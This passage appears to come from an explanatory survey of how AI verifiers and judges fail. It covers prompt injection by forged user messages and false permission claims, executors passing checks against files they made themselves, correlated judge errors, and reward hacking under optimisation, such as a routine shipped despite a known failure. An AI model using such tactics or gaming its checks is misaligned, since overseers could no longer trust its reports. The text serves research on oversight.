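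### Claims hidden in the work

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is judging as one sequence of text. Training can teach it to give the instructions more weight, but nothing in the mechanism stops the other text from influencing the result. *Prompt injection* is the use of such text to steer a model. In the shop's case, the executor could leave a comment in the script telling any reviewer to approve it. A subtler comment would replace the instruction with a claim, such as that the owner had agreed to leave addresses for later. If that were true, the patch would deserve to pass.

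Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that false claims of this second kind are the harder problem. They studied email assistants, but an assistant deciding whether a request is authorised is in much the same position as a verifier. They wrote pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version falsely said that the assistant already had permission to reply. Two prompt injection detectors could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

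The researchers then had a second model write the emails and revise them after each failure, with up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so the repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The most common tactic was to include a forged earlier message from the user. Claude had attributed the claims in the original emails to their sender, but it treated the forged message as coming from the user.

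### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that some of these errors are unavoidable. Their argument is about an agent deciding whether to act, but it applies equally to a verifier deciding whether to accept a patch.

1. The verifier has some evidence that it has checked and some material that it has not. Suppose its tests confirm that names with commas come through the export, and the executor reports that addresses with commas do too.
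2. Two situations fit everything the verifier has. In one, the addresses really do come through and the patch is correct. In the other they do not, and the executor has written the same report.
3. The verifier's decision can depend only on what it has in front of it. It may decide partly at random, but its probability of accepting, *p*, must be the same in both situations.
4. It therefore accepts the wrong patch with probability *p* and rejects the correct one with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

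A verifier that accepts such patches 90% of the time will accept 90% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the right ones. If it follows a fixed rule, it will either accept every wrong patch or reject every right one. A more capable model does no better if the right and wrong patches still look identical to it.

The argument depends on the second premise, which the theorem does not prove. Whether two such situations exist depends on what the verifier can check, what the executor controls and what counts as correct. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that highly autonomous agents will keep meeting such situations, because an adversary can invent new circumstances without limit and each kind of check covers only some of them. This is plausible for an assistant that handles any email, but less obvious for a narrow task with a complete test, such as checking a sudoku grid.

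Extra verified evidence helps by making the second premise false. If the verifier exports one order with a comma in the address, the two situations produce different files, so the verifier can accept in one and reject in the other. A new observation like this can reduce both kinds of error, whereas a warning to be suspicious only lowers *p*, which reduces one kind and increases the other. But the observation covers only what it tests, so a patch that handles commas but fails when an address contains a line break would still look the same as one that handles both.

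The theorem also concerns a pair of situations, not an average error rate. If a verifier accepts reports as true, how often it errs depends on how many of them are false. Training may make false reports common if they earn the same reward for less work.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

The record of the Beppu run showed which date the executor had clicked, so the verifier could have told the run apart from a correct one. It passed the run because it did not use that evidence. In other cases, the evidence never reaches the verifier.

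Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect of withholding evidence by showing verifiers the same recorded run in full and in shortened forms like those real systems use. One form merged several steps into a single action, another hid the steps a helper agent had carried out, and a third removed the earlier history. Under each of the first two forms, the verifiers lost about 31% of the correct verdicts they had reached with the full version, and under the third they lost 20%. Restoring the missing record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

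When a verdict was lost, verifiers that simply gave an answer tended to get it wrong, while those that first had to assess whether they had enough evidence more often declined to decide. Declining is better when the evidence is missing, but a training loop still has to turn that response into a reward. If the loop treats "cannot tell" as a pass, an executor can gain by leaving less evidence.

### Verifiers that collect their own evidence

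The natural response is to let the verifier investigate. Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier divides the investigation among six roles, each filled by a language model with limited information. One lists the claims in the executor's work, another turns the task into requirements, and a critic looks for requirements that are too weak or too strict. The other three propose a check for each requirement, run it, and review whether the result is enough to decide if the work meets the requirement.

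None of the six roles can award a pass. An ordinary program decides the verdict by applying fixed rules to their findings, so text that misleads a role can affect the verdict only through those findings.

In one case the system rejected a program that the benchmark had given full marks. The task was to write a fast routine that performed a calculation on small tables of numbers and satisfied a stated equation. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the equation failed. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one random table of each size, and its speed test did not check the answers. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which is debatable because the failing input mixed numbers of around 10²³ with numbers below 1, and an honest programmer could have missed it. But the executor's own stress test had found a failure of this kind, and the executor delivered the routine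 unchanged.

Sun and colleagues measured how well their verifier chooses between attempts and how much it helps an agent that is still working. With the verifier's feedback, an agent completed 73 of 87 command-line tasks, compared with 63 without it, but runs took about ten times as long. Neither result shows how much of the wrong work the verifier catches.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, did measure that share. Their verifier, Sauron, marks an executor's work against a rubric. An investigator model searches the record of the run and the final state of the files and data, retrieving a small portion at a time. For every fact it relies on, it must state a claim and cite the source. A separate step then retrieves that source, compares exact values mechanically, and sends anything that needs interpretation to a model that sees only the claim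 and the cited passage. Sauron accepts a verdict only if the confirmed claims support it, and marks a criterion as unmet if its budget runs out first.

In one run, a user asked for an updated report on February spending, and the executor replied that the report was done. The saved report gave $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the executor had retrieved came to $1,832.48. Sauron compared the two figures and marked the criterion as unmet. It could not have found the mistake from either figure alone.

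To measure detection and false alarms, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs from recorded runs of a personal assistant. Each pair had one version with an inserted fault, such as a false claim of success or a missing action, and one without it. They gave the pairs to Sauron and to four existing verifiers, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They also tested two of the four with the full record of the run added.

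| Verifier | What it could inspect besides the executor's final reply | Faults detected | False alarms on clean versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, extended | Full record | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, extended | Final state and full record | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and record | 78% | 42% |
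| Sauron | Final state and record | 97% | 2% |

With more evidence, the extended versions of Gandalf and Agent-as-a-Judge detected more faults and raised fewer false alarms, as the indistinguishability argument would suggest. But they still did much worse than Sauron, even though they could inspect the same two sources. When the executor's claims conflicted with the final state, even the extended Gandalf flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones.

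Other tests suggest that Sauron's advantage in these runs came more from finding the right material than from checking the investigator's claims about it. On a sample of 860 criteria, removing Sauron's access to the record lowered its F1 score by 0.15, while turning off the check on each claim lowered it by only 0.03. The balance might differ for an executor trained to mislead the investigator.

The 97% needs similar caution. The researchers inserted faults from 13 templates, and each test concerned the behaviour that its fault affected. All the runs came from one executor, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not trained against Sauron. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written to sway the verifier could still mislead its model-based checks, and that their results do not show the verifier is robust to an executor optimised to exploit it.

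### Evidence that the executor left behind

A verifier with tools can see more, but the executor may have produced much of what it sees. Suppose the verifier finds sample orders and a file of expected results in the shop's folder, runs the repaired script on the orders, and gets output that matches exactly. The verifier ran the test itself, but if the executor prepared both files, the match shows only that the script is consistent with the executor's own expected results.

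Sun and colleagues found this kind of circular check in practice. Their verifier failed to rank a passing attempt first on six of the 36 tasks where the choice mattered. On two of those six, it confirmed a wrong attempt by checking it against files or data that the executor had produced. In a database-recovery task, for instance, it used the executor's repaired database as the standard for the recovered data.

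Sauron's claim check might not catch this, because it establishes whether a source supports a claim, not who wrote the source. Under its instructions, the investigator must not accept something merely because the executor reported it, but a false figure that the executor saved in a spreadsheet is also part of the final state.

One defence is to check the work against material that existed before the executor started. For the export script, the verifier would use the shop's original order records, from a copy that the executor could not edit. Another defence is to work out the answer again, which can take as much work as doing the task and is sometimes impossible. On another two of the six tasks, Sun and colleagues' verifier could not run the decisive checks. One of them required an image-analysis model that did not work in the verifier's sandbox.

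A stronger verifier model is only a partial defence. Sun and colleagues reran some of the cases that their verifier, GPT-5.6-Luna, had misjudged, using the stronger GPT-5.6-Terra instead. One task was to rank documents by similarity to a query and return the fifth. Luna had taken the executor's own ranking as correct and passed a wrong answer. Terra withheld a full pass, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its more cautious requirements. But it did so because one check was unavailable, and every requirement it could check had held. In the database task, Terra accepted the executor's repaired database, as Luna had.

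## Whether a second model makes different mistakes

A verifier with its own workspace and evidence can still misread the task in the same way as the executor. Strict *separation of judgement* means that the verifier's errors are statistically independent of those of the executor and any other verifier, so knowing that one has made an error doesn't help you predict whether another will.

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of the faulty export scripts that human programmers write. If its errors are independent of the executor's, it will accept about 10% of the executor's faulty scripts too. If the executor tends to write scripts that fail on addresses containing commas, and the verifier tends to miss that fault, it will accept far more.

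### Three judges with one blind spot

A common response is to add judges. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.1% of wrong answers pass (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose the three judges share a blind spot that contains 5% of wrong answers, and all three accept every answer in it. Each judge can still have a false-accept rate of 10% if it also accepts about 5.3% of the wrong answers outside the blind spot. But the share of wrong answers accepted by all three is now 5.0%, 50 times as high as before. Testing the judges one at a time would not reveal the difference.

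More than 99% of the wrong answers that pass all three judges are in the blind spot, so training rewards almost no other kind of mistake. The last column of the table shows the result if training moves half of the executor's wrong answers into the blind spot.

| Wrong answers accepted by | Independent errors | 5% in the blind spot | 50% in the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge | 10% | 10% | 52.6% |
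| All three judges | 0.1% | 5.0% | 50.0% |

At that point, the second and third judges add almost nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two judges. If the judges accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

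The first part is what two independent judges would both accept, and the second is what correlation adds. In the example with 5% in the blind spot, the correlation between any two judges is about 0.47. Correlations between real judges are often close to that.

### How much models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Any group of test-takers would show some of this agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

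Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for how often models would agree based on their accuracy alone. If the trend continues, a stronger verifier will make fewer mistakes, but a strong executor will also make a larger share of them.

Correlated errors sharply reduce the value of a large panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors (*ρ*) was 0.39. By a standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), the nine judges carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's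 majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But the nine judges were worth only 2.0 votes on a second test, where they picked the better of two responses and the right choice was fixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, reports a similar 2.6 votes from 21 judge configurations. Its panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a correlated panel can be useful.

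Two model judges can agree well with people and still make many of the same mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two model judges agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other, yet the two models shared about two-thirds of their errors.

The average correlation between pairs of models can understate the risk of a blind spot that affects the whole panel at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models. On tasks with open-ended answers, including mathematics and code, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlation between pairs implied.

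### A new prompt or a new family

Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness made almost no difference to Kohli's panel, which stayed at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94, because it made their errors more alike.

Using judges from different model families helped less than one might expect. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. *SynthAVE* found a larger benefit. The average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

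Lower correlation may do little to reduce the number of errors that get through. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

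If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each judge's false-accept rate reduces that share to 2.0%. Choosing a more accurate second judge can therefore help more than choosing a more different one, although the two goals conflict if accurate models make similar mistakes.

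A different kind of judge can still repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items that a cheaper, faster type of judge had got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. This may be partly because all the judges read the same criteria.

### Shared error and leniency towards a copy

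A judge may pass a similar model's wrong answer because it makes the same mistake, or because it holds that model's work to a lower standard. Either way, training rewards the wrong answer. Hiding which model wrote the answer can help only with the second cause.

In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine language models judged written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

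Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*, after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. But shared errors could produce it without any favouritism, since a judge with no reference answer will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by scoring models against each judge's own answers, which left no room for leniency. These scores still overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge, because every shared mistake counted as correct.

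To isolate a judge's leniency towards its own answers, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* proposes measuring how much more often the judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. This controls for the difficulty of the question but does not fully remove shared error, because the other model may have made a mistake that is easier for the judge to spot.

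Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated leniency from shared error by having judges score selections instead of written answers, on a task with no correct answer. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, their preference for their own disappeared. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true. The judges were therefore lenient without sharing an error, but their leniency depended on the label and not on who had made the selection.

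Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling a model it had written a patch made little difference to its rating. Such labels may matter less when the judge has something concrete to check.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does not always reduce self-preference, either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer weakened this preference by about 8%. The judges may have made the same medical errors when judging as when answering, or they may have preferred familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to how predictable a judge finds the text. This would lead a judge to favour its own writing even with the name removed.

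### Ensembles as a training reward

Well before language models routinely graded each other's work, researchers tried combining *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score responses. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them or by lowering the scores of responses they disagree on.

Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) concluded that a cautious ensemble could prevent the damage from over-optimisation if training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model. In one test, they extended training to 10,000 steps using reward models trained on data with 25% of the labels wrong, and performance stayed stable.

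In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion than Coste and colleagues. They used preferences from people instead of generated labels. For each task and model size, they made 25 reward models by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each five times. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, but disagreed more about responses that training had optimised, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

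The benefit of using an ensemble depended on how its members differed. In one summarisation test, single reward models and ensembles each picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with the original system's output. Picks by single reward models won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and those whose members differed in pretraining won 90%.

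Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits in the trained models that even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent, because all their members rewarded them. Training a chat assistant against one of these ensembles raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training a summariser against one doubled the length of its summaries.

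### Mixed panels of language models

The same problem has occurred with panels of models from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics. The reward depended on how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to repeat its answer and insist that no other conclusion was logical.

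The researchers replaced the single evaluator with a panel of four models from four developers and averaged their scores. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the executor found formulas to which most of the panel gave high scores. One of the four was the executor itself and the others were small, so stronger, fully separate judges might still do better.

Judges on a panel can also reject the same correct work. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". They made the judges strict so that the models would learn to abstain when unsure. The judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

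A majority vote of five judges did not solve this. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers of this kind in the training data. The two trained models generalised the judges' shared doubt to new questions, refusing to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known before training.

Yue and Vance got better results from a much less independent source, each model's own samples from before training. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of these samples agreed on, and for abstaining when the samples disagreed. The models then refused only 9% and 11% of questions about those capitals. The samples shared the executor's errors completely, but they showed no particular uncertainty about former states for training to amplify.

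### Finding errors that every judge shares

When judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, but they can also all be wrong when they agree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part *c* that all the judges share and a part *u* that is specific to that judge. If the two parts are independent, the error in the average score of *J* judges has variance Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Disagreement depends only on *u*, so a panel can agree completely while *c* is large.

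Statistical analysis of the scores cannot recover *c* either. If every judge gives long answers one point too many, the scores look the same as if long answers really were one point better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. As an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the best possible one if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, it approaches a model trained on that bias.

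Averaging still reduces the errors that judges do not share. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models as judges to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single judge's score, and the scores of the chosen answers were less inflated. More complex ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on a simple average. Only 3% of the attempts were correct, so these differences rest on few correct answers.

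Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They give two judge models contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses shared errors where both judges consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Corrected for the models' bias towards accepting claims, it caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

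Adding human judges may bring more independence than adding more models. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have been equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models, though the calculation treats the people as interchangeable.

A few known answers can also help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer to 10% of the training problems, the late collapse disappeared. With only 1%, accuracy declined slightly. These were school problems with a single numerical answer, so the result may not carry over to less clear-cut work. For the export script, the equivalent would be to give the judges the correct output file for one patch in every hundred. This would expose the shared blind spot only if that file included an address with a comma.

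## What growing optimisation does to a fixed verifier

In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, the evaluator first raised the executor's accuracy and then, with longer training, helped to destroy it. The evaluator was a *fixed verifier*, a verifier that stays the same while developers optimise an executor against it. To work out when such a verifier stops helping, researchers need a measure of how much optimisation the executor has undergone.

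### Steps, samples and distance

The simplest measure of optimisation is the number of training steps, each of which is one update to the executor. Steps are easy to count but differ greatly in effect. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request. One of their verifiers checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every answer did, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

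The number of training steps before a model starts exploiting one flaw in a verifier also doesn't predict the number for another flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known weakness, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and trained a model against that judge in eight settings. The model began to exploit the weakness between step 68 and step 478 in six settings and never did in the other two.

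The number of attempts, *n*, is the natural measure of optimisation in best-of-*n* selection, but adding 15 attempts to 1 matters far more than adding 15 to 1,000.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model measures how far training or selection has changed the executor's outputs. For each output, the probability that the optimised executor produces it is divided by the probability that the starting model would have. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimised executor's outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. If every output the executor now produces has become 6.3 times as likely as before, it is log 6.3, or 1.84.

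The standard estimate for best-of-*n* takes a few lines to derive:

1. Rank all possible answers by the verifier's score, and let *u* be the share of answers that score no higher than a given one. For a random answer, *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. The best of *n* answers ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Its density is therefore *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a random answer.
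3. The KL divergence is the average of log(*n u*ⁿ⁻¹), which is log *n* + (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. For the best of *n*, that average is −1/*n*.
4. The result is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Attempts | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, picking the better one cannot raise the KL divergence above log 2, or 0.69, however many attempts the model makes. The formula is accurate when every answer is so unlikely that the attempts rarely repeat, as with long texts.

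A pass-or-fail verifier similarly limits optimisation pressure. If the shop's tests accept a quarter of all patches and the system picks at random among those, the divergence cannot exceed log 4, about 1.39. A verifier with finely graded scores has no such early limit, because another attempt can nearly always score slightly higher.

### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as this distance grows. They worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the large one, and used these smaller models as fixed verifiers.

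With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward *R* followed one curve for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning:

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-*n*

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the verifier and differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* describes how fast true reward rises at first, and *b* describes how strongly the verifier's errors reduce it later.

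For best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so it peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the true reward is *a*²/(4*b*). The gain disappears at *d* = *a*/*b*, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where the true reward is *bd*. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

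With the invented constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, true reward under selection peaks at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 attempts. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25 and roughly 200 billion attempts. Selection slows down as it proceeds because each further unit of divergence multiplies the number of attempts needed by almost three. Reinforcement learning doesn't slow down in this way. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the step count.

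Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data with up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger verifiers and more training data both led to better results and less over-optimisation. A larger executor did not over-optimise more. Executors with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

Two findings limit how developers can use KL divergence. Reinforcement learning required a far larger divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so the measure cannot be used to compare optimisation pressure between methods. Adding a divergence penalty to the reward, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the true reward available at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

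True reward can fall only if the link between score and quality weakens as the executor moves away from the answers on which the verifier was trained. For example, a verifier may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the scores cannot explain the fall. If each score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scores would favour some answers that were merely lucky, but true reward would still rise.

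Gao and colleagues expected the curves to stop holding for models that could deliberately manipulate a verifier, which their own models could not do. Today's executors are far more capable, so the exact formulas are best treated as a description of those earlier models.

### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 experiments found no clear rule for how the peak moves with the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a verifier has learned from *M* comparisons and the executor can move by a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*).

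The proof treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. An executor that may move further can be more selective, which raises the expected reward by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. But *M* comparisons carry information about at most 2*M* answers, and the best of those is only about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above average. Once the expected reward reaches that level, moving further cannot increase it.

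The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify an extra KL divergence of about 2.3. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward. They trained much smaller verifiers on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 answers. The peak in true reward closely followed √log *M*, which grows by only 40% from the smallest training set to the largest. Plain log *M* fitted nearly as well in some settings, while √*M* and *M* fitted far worse.

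The theorem gives an upper limit on the gain but does not establish how far true reward falls if optimisation continues. The tests also covered only selection and a reweighting that imitates training, and they used a model instead of human judges.

A better verifier can delay the fall in quality or hide it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), executors trained against judges that answer without reasoning followed the 2022 pattern: the training judge's scores rose while a stronger judge's scores began to drop. Executors trained against reasoning judges earned very high scores from the stronger judge too. Those scores are encouraging, but the stronger judge is also a language model and may reward some of the same mistakes as the training judge.

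### A case where the true reward is known exactly

Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the true reward. Their access-control rules depend on ten features of a request, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A program can work out which features decided each case, and an explanation earns full marks if it cites exactly those features.

One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. An explanation that cites nearly every feature always passes that test. After 150 steps of training against this verifier, the average score it gave was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features for a decision that depended on three. Training on the exact reward for the same number of steps raised the true score to 0.871.

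Another flawed verifier could not distinguish certain related features, but it still ranked most pairs of explanations correctly. Two runs against it ended with true scores of 0.844 and 0.806, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for two runs on the exact reward. The researchers class such flaws as harmless. The gap between 0.806 and 0.905 leaves some doubt about that, but both runs against the flawed verifier ended well above the starting level. Whether a verifier ranks the better answer first seems to matter more than how close its scores are to the true ones.

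### When a verifier is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea of order to define hackability formally. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Here one reward function is the verifier's and the other is the true one.

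Suppose the executor can write three kinds of patch for the shop: correct ones, ones that repair only names, and broken ones. The tests accept the first two kinds. If the executor must always write the same kind, the tests never rank a worse policy above a better one, although they treat correct and names-only patches as equal. If it can mix kinds, the tests can rank a worse policy higher. For example, an executor that writes half correct and half broken patches passes and is right 50% of the time, but it ranks below one that writes only names-only patches, which always passes despite never being right.

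Skalse and colleagues proved that this is typical. Their main theorem applies when a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy along with every slight adjustment of its probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions that each rank some policies above others are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically. For finite sets, they proved that any true reward can be paired with another that makes some distinctions, ranks the policies somewhat differently and is still not hackable. The shop's tests are an example when the executor must always write the same kind of patch. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the finite-set result needs a small extra condition, which excludes sets whose policies all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action.

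Training adjusts probabilities gradually, so the less hopeful result applies. Considering only policies that the verifier scores highly does not avoid it, because those policies also contain an open set. Staying close to the starting model does not avoid it either if that model gives every action some probability, because the policies within any fixed KL divergence of it then contain an open set too.

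But the theorem proves only that a badly ranked pair exists. It doesn't show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or how much worse the result would be. Suppose the executor starts with 30% correct, 30% names-only and 40% broken patches, and training removes the broken ones while leaving the ratio of the other two unchanged. The share of correct patches rises to 50%, even though the tests are hackable. The share falls only if training favours names-only patches over correct ones, perhaps because names-only patches are easier to write.

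Limiting training also limits the damage. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to the square root of half the KL divergence. This limit is 0.1 at a divergence of 0.02, but at 1.84, the estimate for best-of-16, it is 0.96, which rules out almost nothing. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means restricting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation, but their theorem does not establish when to stop optimising.

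### Rubrics with a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the damage separately for each criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a verifier decided which criteria an answer met. The reward was the combined weight of the desirable criteria the answer met and the undesirable ones it avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

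For the shop, a rubric might give 5 points if orders with commas in names and addresses are handled correctly, 3 if prices are unchanged, and 2 if the owner can follow the explanation. A clearly explained patch that fixes only names and leaves prices unchanged should get 5 points out of 10, a reward of 0.5. If the verifier wrongly gives it the first 5 points as well, the reward is 1.0.

In each subject, the researchers ran the same training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then measured the results with a *reference panel* of stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used to train the executor.

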